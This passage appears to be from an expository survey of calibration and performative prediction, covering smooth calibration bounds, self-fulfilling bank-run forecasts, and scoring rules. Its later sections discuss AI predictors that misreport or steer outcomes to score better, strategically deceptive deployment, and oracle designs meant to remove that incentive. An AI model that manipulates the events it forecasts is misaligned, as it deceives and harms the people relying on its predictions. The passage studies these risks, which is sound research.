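With this measure, the forecaster no longer has to balance the grid against luck. Suppose she knows each day's chance and announces it almost exactly. Divide her forecasts into $1/\delta$ groups of width $\delta$, each used on about $\delta T$ days. Luck in each group is then of order $\sqrt{\delta T}$, but the weight $w$ can change by only about $\delta$ from one group to the next. Treating neighboring groups differently therefore adds at most about

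$$\frac1\delta \cdot \delta \cdot \sqrt{\delta T} = \sqrt{\delta T}.$$

This error shrinks as the groups get narrower, so summing it over widths of 1, ½, ¼ and so on gives a total of order $\sqrt{T}$. Ordinary calibration lacks the factor $\delta$, so each finer division adds more error than the last. Qiao and Zheng use the minimax theorem to extend the result to a forecaster who doesn't know the outcomes' probabilities.

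Their proof doesn't provide a procedure, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a very simple deterministic one. It stays close to an imaginary forecaster who can see one day ahead. Let the permitted forecasts be $0, \frac1m, \ldots, 1$. The real forecaster finds two neighboring values where it has not rained too rarely at the lower one or too often at the upper one, and announces either of them. The imaginary forecaster waits for the outcome, then chooses the upper value if it rains and the lower value if it is dry.

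This is how Gupta and Ramdas score their interval forecasts. The cumulative error at each of the $m+1$ values never exceeds 1, whatever the weather does. Replacing each forecast value with the frequency of rain observed there would therefore change the imaginary forecasts by at most $m + 1$ in total. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most $\frac1m$ a day, so their calibration distance is at most

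$$\frac{T}{m} + m + 1,$$

which equals $2\sqrt{T}+1$ when $m = \sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, she needs a table of 1,001 values, and she would have to change her forecasts by only about 0.2 percentage points on average to make them perfectly calibrated. The bound also holds if the public hears each forecast before it acts.

### An adversary that follows the error

Fair coin flips force an ordinary calibration error of order $\sqrt{T}$, but Qiao and Zheng show that they don't force a smooth calibration error that large. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains on each of a million days. The forecaster says 50% for the first 500,000 days, and it rains on 354 more days than expected, a typical surplus. If she then says 50.14% for the next 250,000 days, it will rain on about 354 fewer days than she forecasts, on average. The surplus at 50% and the expected shortage at 50.14% nearly cancel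 because the two forecasts are so close. A test with a slope of 1 gives them weights that differ by only 0.0014, so it measures an error of only about $354 \times 0.0014 = 0.5$.

Luck will cause a new error during those 250,000 days, which she can correct over the next 125,000, and so on. With a careful version of this method, the calibration distance grows only like a power of $\log T$. In Qiao and Zheng's argument, nature therefore tosses coins only until the error is large enough, then makes the remaining days all rainy or all dry. This forces a smooth error of order $T^{1/3}$.

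Ji and Gu's nature makes these corrections expensive by changing the chance of rain with the forecaster's accumulated error. Let

$$S_{t-1} = \sum_{s<t} (y_s - p_s)$$

be the number of rainy days so far minus the number implied by her forecasts. Nature sets $r = \sqrt{T}/3$ and makes it rain on day $t$ with probability

$$q_t = \frac12 + \frac{S_{t-1}}{4r}.$$

As long as $S$ stays between $-r$ and $r$, this chance is between 25% and 75%. Once $S$ reaches $r$, nature makes it rain every day, and once $S$ reaches $-r$, nature keeps every day dry. The error then cannot shrink, so the forecaster ends with a smooth error of at least $\sqrt{T}/3$.

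To avoid this, she has to keep pushing $S$ back towards zero. With a million rounds, $r$ is about 333, so after 100 unexpected rainy days the chance of rain is 57.5%. She has to forecast a higher chance than that to reduce $S$ on average. When it has rained less than forecast, the true chance is below 50%, and she has to forecast a lower one. Her forecasts therefore become too extreme in both directions, and the test $w(p) = \frac12 - p$ detects this.

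For example, suppose she says 57.6%, so that $S$ falls by an average of 0.001 that day. The test score rises by an average of $0.076 \times 0.001 = 0.000076$. If the coin were fair, she could reduce $S$ by the same amount by saying 50.1%, and the score would rise by only $0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$.

The proof combines the test score $A$ with the squared error $S^2$. Write $\lambda = 1/(4r)$. Given the past, the expected changes in round $t$ are

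$$\begin{aligned}
\text{change in } A &= (q_t - p_t)^2 - \lambda S_{t-1}(q_t - p_t),\\
\text{change in } S^2 &= q_t(1-q_t) + (q_t - p_t)^2 + 2S_{t-1}(q_t - p_t).
\end{aligned}$$

If she tries to reduce $S^2$ through the last term, $A$ rises. These two terms cancel in the sum $A + \frac{\lambda}{2}S^2$, so the sum grows by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}q_t(1-q_t)$ on average. Since $q_t$ stays between 25% and 75%, this is at least $9/(128\sqrt{T})$ per round, or about $0.07\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds if nature never has to switch to constant weather. Allowing for that switch, Ji and Gu prove a lower bound of $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$, or about $0.058\sqrt{T}$. They credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with part of the proof ideas and say they verified the details themselves.

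Nature can even fix the weather in advance by simulating the whole game with the average of the forecasts that the forecaster's procedure might draw at each point. Ji and Gu show that randomizing around this average cannot reduce the forecaster's error below the same lower bound. The smooth calibration error is therefore of order $\sqrt{T}$ whether nature is oblivious, adaptive or forecast-aware.

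### What the exponents hide

The unstated constants are not 1, and after a million rounds they matter much more than the exponents. If they were all 1, the best possible ordinary calibration error at that point would be between 1,834 and 9,498, or about 0.18% to 0.95% per round.

Even if the constants are equal, going from $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{0.662942288}$ reduces the error by only 5% after a million rounds, and halving it would take about $10^{81}$ rounds. Dai and Fishelson's limit on the number of surviving signs also includes a constant of about $2 \times 10^{20}$. With equal numbers of cells and moves, their limit is lower than the number of cells only on boards with more than about $10^{593}$ cells. Dai and Fishelson were trying to lower the exponent, not the constant, so the strategy may work better than their limit implies.

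The lower bounds have a similar problem. In Qiao and Valiant's proof, nature treats an error as large enough to protect once it reaches

$$\frac{1}{1440}\sqrt{\frac{T}{k^{\alpha}\ln T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of cells and $k^\alpha$ the number of moves. With their settings and a million rounds, this is about 0.08 of a rainy day. Fair coin flips already cause an error of about 400 days for a forecaster who always says 50%.

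For a record of realistic length, Hart's bound is more informative than the newer upper bounds because its constant is 1. The results for smooth calibration also have usable constants. Qiao and Zheng cite a proof that the smooth error is at most twice the calibration distance, so after a million rounds the simple deterministic procedure guarantees a smooth error of at most 4,002, or 0.4% per round. In Ji and Gu's construction, nature can force a smooth error of at least 58. All these figures describe the worst case, and the error may be much smaller for ordinary weather.

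### More than two outcomes

A forecaster who distinguishes rain, snow and sunshine announces three probabilities that add up to 100%. If she rounds them to multiples of 10%, she has 66 possible forecasts. With ten outcomes she has 92,378, and she must use each one on enough days for chance errors to average out. With $d$ outcomes and a precision of $1/N$, the number of possible forecasts grows like $N^{d-1}$. Reducing the chance errors to the size of the rounding error then takes on the order of $N^{d+1}$ rounds, which is $N^3$ for yes/no events and $N^{11}$ for ten outcomes.

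Peng (2025) avoided this growth in *High Dimensional Online Calibration in Polynomial Time*. His forecaster chooses at random among simple rules that announce how often each outcome occurred in some recent period. With $d$ possible outcomes, the average error falls to $\varepsilon$ after $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ rounds, where $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ means at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds is therefore polynomial in the number of outcomes. The method helps only when there are many outcomes and rough accuracy is enough. For yes/no events and an error of 10%, even a constant of 1 in the exponent would give $2^{100}$ rounds, compared with Hart's 1,000. Fishelson and colleagues (2025) proved in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* that with enough outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

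The daily fixed-point problem is also harder for a deterministic forecaster when there are many possible outcomes. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) proves that an efficient procedure with a low weak calibration error could be used to compute approximate Nash equilibria efficiently. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can find one in every game.

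## Choosing among several self-consistent forecasts

When several forecasts are self-consistent, calibration gives no reason to prefer one to another. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who think a run is likely withdraw their money, which makes it likelier. In a slightly altered version of their example, the chance of a run after a forecast of $p$ is

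$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.5)(p - 0.9).$$

The product is zero at 10%, 50% and 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. The newspaper will be perfectly calibrated whether it gives every bank of this kind a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, because the share of banks that have a run will match the forecast.

Self-consistent forecasts can have different expected Brier scores. If a forecast $p$ is self-consistent, the event happens with probability $p$. The score is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected score is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

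| Forecast | Banks with a run | Calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |

A newspaper that wants a low Brier score will avoid announcing 50%, but it has no preference between 10% and 90%, although the banks' customers would certainly prefer 10%. If the lowest self-consistent forecast were 15% instead, its expected score would be about 0.13, compared with 0.09 for 90%. The newspaper would then prefer to announce 90% and help cause runs at nine out of ten banks.

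Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove this preference for extremes. *Strictly proper* scoring rules, such as the Brier score, give the best expected score only to the true probability when forecasts can't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others scores worse than at least one of them. So the best-scoring self-consistent forecast for a yes/no event is always the lowest or the highest.

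### When accuracy rewards dishonesty

The newspaper could get an even better score by announcing 0%, but that forecast would be wrong, because about 7% of the banks would then have a run. Its expected Brier score would be about 0.07, lower than for any of the three self-consistent forecasts.

This can happen even if there is only one self-consistent forecast. Consider again a prediction of death that makes death more likely, with $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$. The self-consistent forecast is 40%. For any response function, writing $f$ for $f(p)$, the expected Brier score is

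$$f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2 = p^2 - 2pf + f = (p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and it is largest when the event has a 50% chance. If the forecast can't affect the event, the second term is fixed, so the forecaster can only improve her score by being more accurate. Here she can also improve it by making the event more predictable.

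| Forecast | Chance of death | Error term | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

With this response function, her expected score simplifies to $0.2 + 0.1p$, so her best announcement is 0%, after which 20% of the patients die. Her false forecast happens to save lives. But with $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$, where the honest forecast is 60%, the expected score is $0.3 - 0.1p$. Her best announcement would then be 100%, and 80% of the patients would die.

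The distortion is often smaller when people act to prevent what she predicts. With $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$, she gets the best score by announcing 57.5% instead of the honest 60%, and the event then happens about 61% of the time. To find the best announcement in general, set the derivative of the expected score to zero:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $f'(p)$ is the slope of the response function. Her error is the slope times the distance of her forecast from 50%. An honest forecast between 0% and 100% can therefore be the best one only if it is exactly 50% or the response function is flat at that point.

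Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some response function with a slope below 1 and a single self-consistent forecast. Their proof starts with a public that believes every forecast, so that $f(p) = p$ and every forecast is self-consistent. Some forecasts then score better than others. If the response shifts slightly towards 40%, say to $f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04$, only 40% is self-consistent, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. But announcing 0% makes the event happen only 4% of the time, for a better expected score of 0.04.

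They also show that such cases are not rare. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability that an honest forecast between 0% and 100% has the best score is zero. To estimate the size of the errors, they simulated random linear responses with five possible outcomes. In the 948 simulations that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the five squared differences.) These were toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of how much real forecasters would gain from misreporting.

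### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues find scoring rules that keep the error arbitrarily small if the slope of the response function has a known bound. These rules make the penalty for a misreport grow exponentially with the probability, so the forecaster always loses more from a large error than she could gain by moving the outcome.

But the penalty for misreporting then varies greatly with the true probability. If the slope is at most 0.5 and the error must stay within one percentage point, an exponential rule must penalize a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other, and that an AI system trained this way might predict probabilities near 50%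 badly. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

When there are several self-consistent forecasts, even the exponential rules favor one end of the range. In the bank example, a rule whose penalties rise with the probability favors 90%, and its mirror image favors 10%. The choice of rule therefore also determines how many banks will have a run.

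### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning researchers study the same conflict under the name *performative prediction*, which covers any model whose use changes the data it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from its own use. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that results from using that model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a single probability with a strictly proper scoring rule, stable means self-consistent. In the example of predicting death, the stable forecast is 40% and the optimal one is 0%.

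*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes a lender whose predictions affect whether applicants repay. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second would repay without the lender's influence. Each percentage point by which the lender's forecast for a group exceeds 50% raises that group's repayment rate by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

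| | First group: forecast | First group: repays | Second group: forecast | Second group: repays | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 30% | 35% | 0.230 |

The optimal model never has a higher loss than the stable one, but in this example it achieves its lower loss by exaggerating the difference between the groups, which widens the actual difference, so the second group has good reason to prefer the stable model.

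Someone who checks a stable model against data collected while it is in use will find nothing wrong with it, even if another model would have led to a lower loss. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers.

A common way to reach a stable model is to retrain repeatedly on the latest data. For a single probability, this means announcing $f(p)$ after $p$. If the newspaper starts at 45%, its next forecasts are 43.8% and 42.4%, and they eventually approach 10%, but if it starts at 55%, they approach 90%. The forecasts settle at 50% only if they start exactly there, because the slope of $f$ at 50% is 1.24, so each step moves a nearby forecast further away. As *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes, standard proofs that retraining converges require the data to react only weakly to the model.

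Newer methods do not need this condition. Perdomo's online procedure finds correct public forecasts even if the response jumps, and Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasts that pass suitable calibration tests are also performatively stable. The method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also allows jumps and finds a stable point with exponentially fewer trial deployments, but it does not help forecasters decide which stable point to choose.

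Perdomo also asked whether the correct forecasts that economists sought in 1954 are worth having. In his example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is self-consistent. A forecaster who randomly chooses between 50% and a value just above it can pass every calibration test that changes continuously with the forecast, to within an error as small as she likes. Her Brier score is about 0.25, nearly the worst possible here. If she announced 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and her score would be 0.01.

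Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But announcing 100% also scores 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a bank run, the difference between the two forecasts that score 0.01 matters far more than the difference between scores of 0.25 and 0.01, and the Brier score doesn't measure it.

### Trained predictors

Whether a trained system gives honest forecasts depends partly on how it is trained. Suppose that after each outcome the system moves its forecast slightly towards what happened, treating the outcome as given. With $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$, its average step is proportional to $f(p) - p$, so the forecast settles at 40%. If the training instead tries out different forecasts and keeps those with the best average scores, the forecast will move towards 0%, because this method also rewards the forecast's effect on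 the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues think the first kind of training could be safer. Its forecasts are honest, and if several are self-consistent, the one the system reaches is determined by its starting point rather than by a preference for predictable outcomes. This removes the incentive to influence events, but a system that starts at 55% in the bank example will still end up at 90%.

Abram Demski, who writes about AI alignment, explored the worry about such systems in a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. He relates the story to *oracle AI*, meaning AI systems that only answer questions, and to *inner optimizers*, parts of a trained system that pursue their own goals. If training for accuracy produced an inner optimizer whose goal was accurate prediction, it might choose answers that make the world easier to predict, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

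John Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), questioned whether the system would know that it was making the predictions. It might have a model of the world that includes the Predict-O-Matic without recognizing this as itself. Such a system would be less likely to plan how to use its influence. But self-fulfilling forecasts don't require a plan, since simple retraining can lead the newspaper to 90%.

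### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that the original design occasionally withholds an answer from its users, and the oracle always gives the answer that would best predict the future if that answer were withheld. The answers that people read can't affect the oracle's reward, so it has no incentive to use them to manipulate people. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram of what can influence the reward.

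However, the oracle's forecasts stop being correct once people read them. For the hospital with $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$, the oracle would forecast 90%, and publishing this would cut the chance of overcrowding to 45%. The hospital may want this effect, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that warnings about risks ought to be self-defeating. But a manager deciding how many nurses to call in needs the 60% forecast, which takes the public's reaction into account.

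Withholding forecasts is also slow and sometimes harmful. If the oracle withholds one forecast in a hundred, collecting 1,000 scored forecasts takes about 100,000 rounds, and people get no warning in any of those 1,000 cases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information an answer can contain. This should prevent elaborate manipulation, but the choice between answers as short as "10%" and "90%" can still determine whether a bank survives.

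### Forecasting each possible reaction

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. Suppose there will be many infections unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. No single forecast can be correct, but the forecaster can say "100% without distancing, 0% with it", which is correct whatever the government does. This works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the government's decision. If people also stay at home because they have read the forecast, the forecast for each action can again change the outcome it predicts.

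A forecaster who gives conditional forecasts can still improve her expected score by lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision maker wants an event to happen and can choose between two actions. The event has a 50% chance with the first and a 25% chance with the second. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the decision maker picks the first action and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely says 20% for the first action, the decision maker picks the second and the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.19. The outcome can't expose the lie because the decision maker never takes the first action.

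They prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems for every way a forecast might influence the action. One solution is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. She then has no reason to push him towards the worse action, but she would earn just as much by saying 90% for the first action as by saying 50%. A small bonus for accuracy corrects this, if the decision maker knows how small it must be to avoid affecting the choice of action.

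Their other solution is to remove the reward for predictability. If the event happened in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent cases with the same forecast $p$, the forecaster's penalty is

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for luck, so the expected penalty is exactly $(f(p) - p)^2$. In the prediction of death, the expected penalty is now 0 for a forecast of 40% and 0.04 for a forecast of 0%, so the honest forecast gets the lower penalty. The method needs at least two cases, so it can't score the forecast of a single election or pandemic. In the bank example, 10%, 50% and 90% all have an expected penalty of 0, so the forecaster no longer favors the extremes, but someone else has to choose among the three.

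In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed alternatives for a model in which the user can conduct audits.

### Competing forecasters

In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, so that one can gain only what the others lose. In the example with two actions, suppose each forecaster's score is her rival's Brier score minus her own. If one forecaster lies about the first action and the decision maker takes the second, both get the same Brier score and she gains nothing. If he takes the first action anyway, she loses 0.09 on average, the square of her 30-point error. Hudson proves that this kind of competition removes the incentive to influence the action, and that no other kind of scoring can do so.

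In Hudson's toy experiments, models trained to compete did not learn to influence outcomes, even where the environment encouraged it. Competition also removed this behavior from models that had already learned it, faster and more fully than taking away the incentive did.

The method requires two forecasters who are about equally well informed. If one knows much more than her rival about a particular action, she will usually beat him when the decision maker takes it, so she again has a reason to recommend it.

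### Choosing by consequences

Whoever publishes the forecast could also choose the self-consistent one with the best consequences. In the bank example this is 10%, because fewer banks fail than with either alternative. The public isn't deceived, since the forecast is true once announced.

The forecaster should choose only among self-consistent forecasts. If she may say anything that improves the outcome, she should announce a 0% chance of death in the medical example, even though 20% of the patients will die. Families who discover this will stop believing her, which will change the response function that the benefit depended on.

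Even an honest forecaster needs to know roughly where the self-consistent forecasts lie before she can choose among them, and she can't learn this by staying at one of them. A newspaper that has always forecast 90%, with a perfect record, has no evidence about whether a forecast of 10% would also be correct. To find out, it would have to announce forecasts that it doesn't yet know to be correct. The choice is also harder when people disagree about which outcome they want. If two candidates could each win an election because a forecast favored them, a forecaster who chooses between the two self-consistent forecasts is helping to choose the winner. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one option is to use an honest AI forecaster only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and its consequences are acceptable.

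## What a calibrated record proves about the forecaster

A good calibration record does not prove knowledge, because a forecaster can be calibrated by hedging without knowing anything about the weather. If rainy and sunny days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who is right every day are both calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score.

### The two parts of the Brier score

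To see where the difference comes from, group the days by forecast. If it rained on a fraction $\bar{y}$ of the days with forecast $p$, the average squared error on those days is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + (\bar{y}-p)^2$. Averaging over all days gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n_T(p)}{T}\,\bar{y}_T(p)\bigl(1-\bar{y}_T(p)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement}} + \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n_T(p)}{T}\bigl(\bar{y}_T(p)-p\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}}.$$

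The calibration part is the squared version of the calibration error. The refinement part measures how mixed the weather is within each group, and lower is better. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labeling the bins. Refinement depends only on the sorting. In alternating weather, three forecasters compare as follows.

| Forecasts | Refinement | Calibration | Brier score |
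|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on rainy days, 25% on dry days | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster is miscalibrated, but anyone who learns to read "75%" as "certain rain" can use her forecasts to be right every day. Nobody can do this with the third forecaster's forecasts.

The invented ten-day record from the beginning has a Brier score of 0.242, the sum of 0.225 for refinement and 0.017 for calibration. It rained on four of the ten days, so someone who said 40% every day would have scored 0.240. Compared with that, the forecaster's sorting improved her score by 0.015, but her wrong labels worsened it by 0.017.

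Even that gain may be luck, because splitting days into more groups can lower the refinement score but never raise it. If she never repeats a forecast, every group contains a single day, refinement is zero, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration. Separating the Brier score into calibration and refinement is therefore informative only when she uses each forecast many times.

### Calibeating

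Foster and Vohra's theorem shows that a forecaster can become calibrated by ignoring what she knows. Foster and Hart ask whether she can do it without losing her expertise. In hindsight this is easy. If it rained on 40% of the days when she said 70%, she changes each 70% to 40%, and does the same for her other forecasts. The days are still grouped as before, so refinement doesn't change, and the Brier score falls by its calibration part. Foster and Hart call an improvement of at least this size "calibeating".

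A second forecaster can also do this day by day. Whenever she says 70%, he announces how often it has rained on the earlier days when she said 70%. The first time, he can announce anything. If rainy and dry days alternate, and the first forecaster says 75% for each rainy day and 25% for each dry one, he announces 100% and 0% from the third day on.

In general, if she has used $N$ different forecasts in $T$ days, his Brier score exceeds her refinement score by at most

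$$\frac{N}{T}\left(\ln\frac{T}{N}+1\right).$$

With ten forecasts this is 0.056 after 1,000 days and 0.008 after 10,000. The proof compares the frequency he uses with the final one, which he can't know yet. Within a group of $n$ days,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y}_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac1i\right)(y_i-\bar{y}_{i-1})^2,$$

where $\bar{y}_i$ is the frequency after $i$ days. On the $i$-th day, using the earlier frequency therefore costs him at most an extra $1/i$, and these costs add up to no more than $\ln n + 1$.

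The bound holds for any weather, even if an adversary chooses it. But the second forecaster's rule is deterministic, so an adversary can still make him miscalibrated. Foster and Hart give a randomized version of the rule that calibeats the first forecaster and is also calibrated.

The theorem compares both forecasters on the same outcomes, which matters when people react to the published forecast. In the medical example with $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$, a physician who always announces 0% has a Brier score of 0.20, of which 0.04 is calibration error, so correcting the forecasts seems likely to lower the score to 0.16. But publishing the corrected forecasts raises the death rate, and the forecasts settle at 40% with a Brier score of 0.24. The theorem still holds, because announcing 0% would have scored 0.40 on the new outcomes.

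### Passing tests without knowledge

An inspector could demand more than calibration by also comparing the average forecast with the frequency of rain on days after rain, on Sundays, or after three dry days in a row. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) proved that a forecaster who knows the inspector's list of such tests can pass all of them whatever the weather does, even if the list is countably infinite.

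Each day the forecaster combines the past errors of the tests that apply, giving more weight to tests with large errors and to tests that have covered few days. For yes/no events, Lehrer's construction is very crude. She announces a 100% chance of rain if the combined error shows too much rain so far relative to her forecasts, and 0% if it shows too little, so today's weather can't push the combined error further in the same direction.

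If a fair coin decides the weather, this forecaster passes every test on the list, yet it rains on about half the days when she says 100% and about half the days when she says 0%, so her calibration error is 0.5. Lehrer's tests don't detect this because they select days by what happened earlier, not by today's forecast. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) explains how Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra fixed this in 2003 by allowing tests to select days by today's forecast as well. A forecaster who randomizes can still pass any countable list of these tests.

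Such a list can include every check that a computer program could run. No program can run a forecasting method that passes all of those checks, as Lehrer notes for his own version. This agrees with V'yugin's result that every computable forecasting rule fails some computable test.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a broader result in the same year, which covers any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of rounds. If a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes such a test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes.

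The proof resembles Hart's minimax proof of calibration. If the forecaster knew nature's probabilities, she could announce them and pass. Nature can't escape by choosing its probabilities at random, because a random choice among distributions is itself a distribution, which she could announce. By a minimax theorem, she therefore has one randomized strategy that works against every nature. The order of the quantifiers is

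$$\forall\,\text{test}\quad \exists\,\text{strategy}\quad \forall\,\text{outcomes}:\quad \Pr(\text{pass})\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The forecaster may choose her strategy after learning the test. No strategy passes every test, since Oakes's argument shows that for any forecasting scheme there is a test and a sequence of outcomes on which the scheme fails. Keeping the test secret helps the inspector less than one might expect. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, and that this mixture is itself a test covered by Sandroni's theorem.

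### Tests that the ignorant fail

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed a different kind of test, in which the forecaster must state her whole probability distribution $P$ over infinite weather records at the start. The inspector assigns each $P$ a set of records that has probability one under $P$ but is meagre (small in the topological sense Belot uses). The forecaster passes if the actual record is in that set.

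Sandroni replied that an ignorant forecaster can pass some of these tests. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, then constructed a test that she can't pass. They assumed the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It implies that some uncountable set $L$ of weather records shares only countably many records with every meagre set.

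Dekel and Feinberg remove all records in $L$ from the passing set for $P$, except those to which $P$ gives positive probability. This doesn't lower an informed forecaster's chance of passing, because only countably many records are removed and each has probability zero. An ignorant forecaster who draws $P$ at random can pass on a record in $L$ only if $P$ gives that record positive probability. However she draws $P$, this has a positive chance of happening for only countably many records, so she is certain to fail on all the others in $L$.

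However, these records may never matter in practice. Suppose that $P$ gives each record probability zero, as a fair coin does. The original passing set has probability one and contains only countably many records from $L$, so $L$ has probability zero. Anyone with such beliefs is certain that the weather will not follow any of the records on which the test is sure to expose her.

The test also needs an infinite record before it can pass anyone. A variant rejects an ignorant forecaster after finitely many rounds but has a small chance of rejecting an expert, and Foster and Vohra warn that the wait can be extremely long. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that uses the axiom of choice instead of the continuum hypothesis. These tests also use what the forecaster would have said after weather that never occurred. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass if the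 inspector may use only her actual forecasts and must reject within finite time. Eran Shmaya later proved the same result without the time limit.

Limits on the forecaster's computing power give the inspector a more practical advantage. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors, and rejects anyone who did not give correct factorizations a high probability. To pass, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

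Comparing forecasters also helps. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein can identify her within a fixed number of rounds. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when none of the forecasters knows these probabilities, they can still pass comparative tests with false forecasts.

### When honesty looks worse

On a finite record, a forecaster who announces the true probabilities can look less calibrated than one who doesn't. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with blocks of three days. The first day is equally likely to be rainy or dry, the second is always dry, and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster who knows this gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. A hedger says 50% on the first day and again on whichever later day has the opposite weather, so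 it rains on exactly half of her 50% days.

| After 100 blocks | Expected calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| Hedger | 0 | 0.167 |

The honest forecaster's error comes from chance, since the number of heads typically differs from half the tosses by about four. The hedger corrects for this by forecasting 50% on 100 days when she knows what the weather will be, which doubles her Brier score.

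The gap in calibration can be much larger. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider days whose chances of rain all differ and lie between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster never repeats a forecast, so each day forms its own group and her calibration error averages about 0.48. Someone who always says 50% has an error of about 0.013 after 1,000 days. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.241 compared with 0.25.

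Hartline and colleagues also show that replacing all forecasts with their average never increases the calibration error under the usual measures, including smooth calibration. In the ten-day record, forecasting 46% every day would have reduced the error from 0.10 to 0.06.

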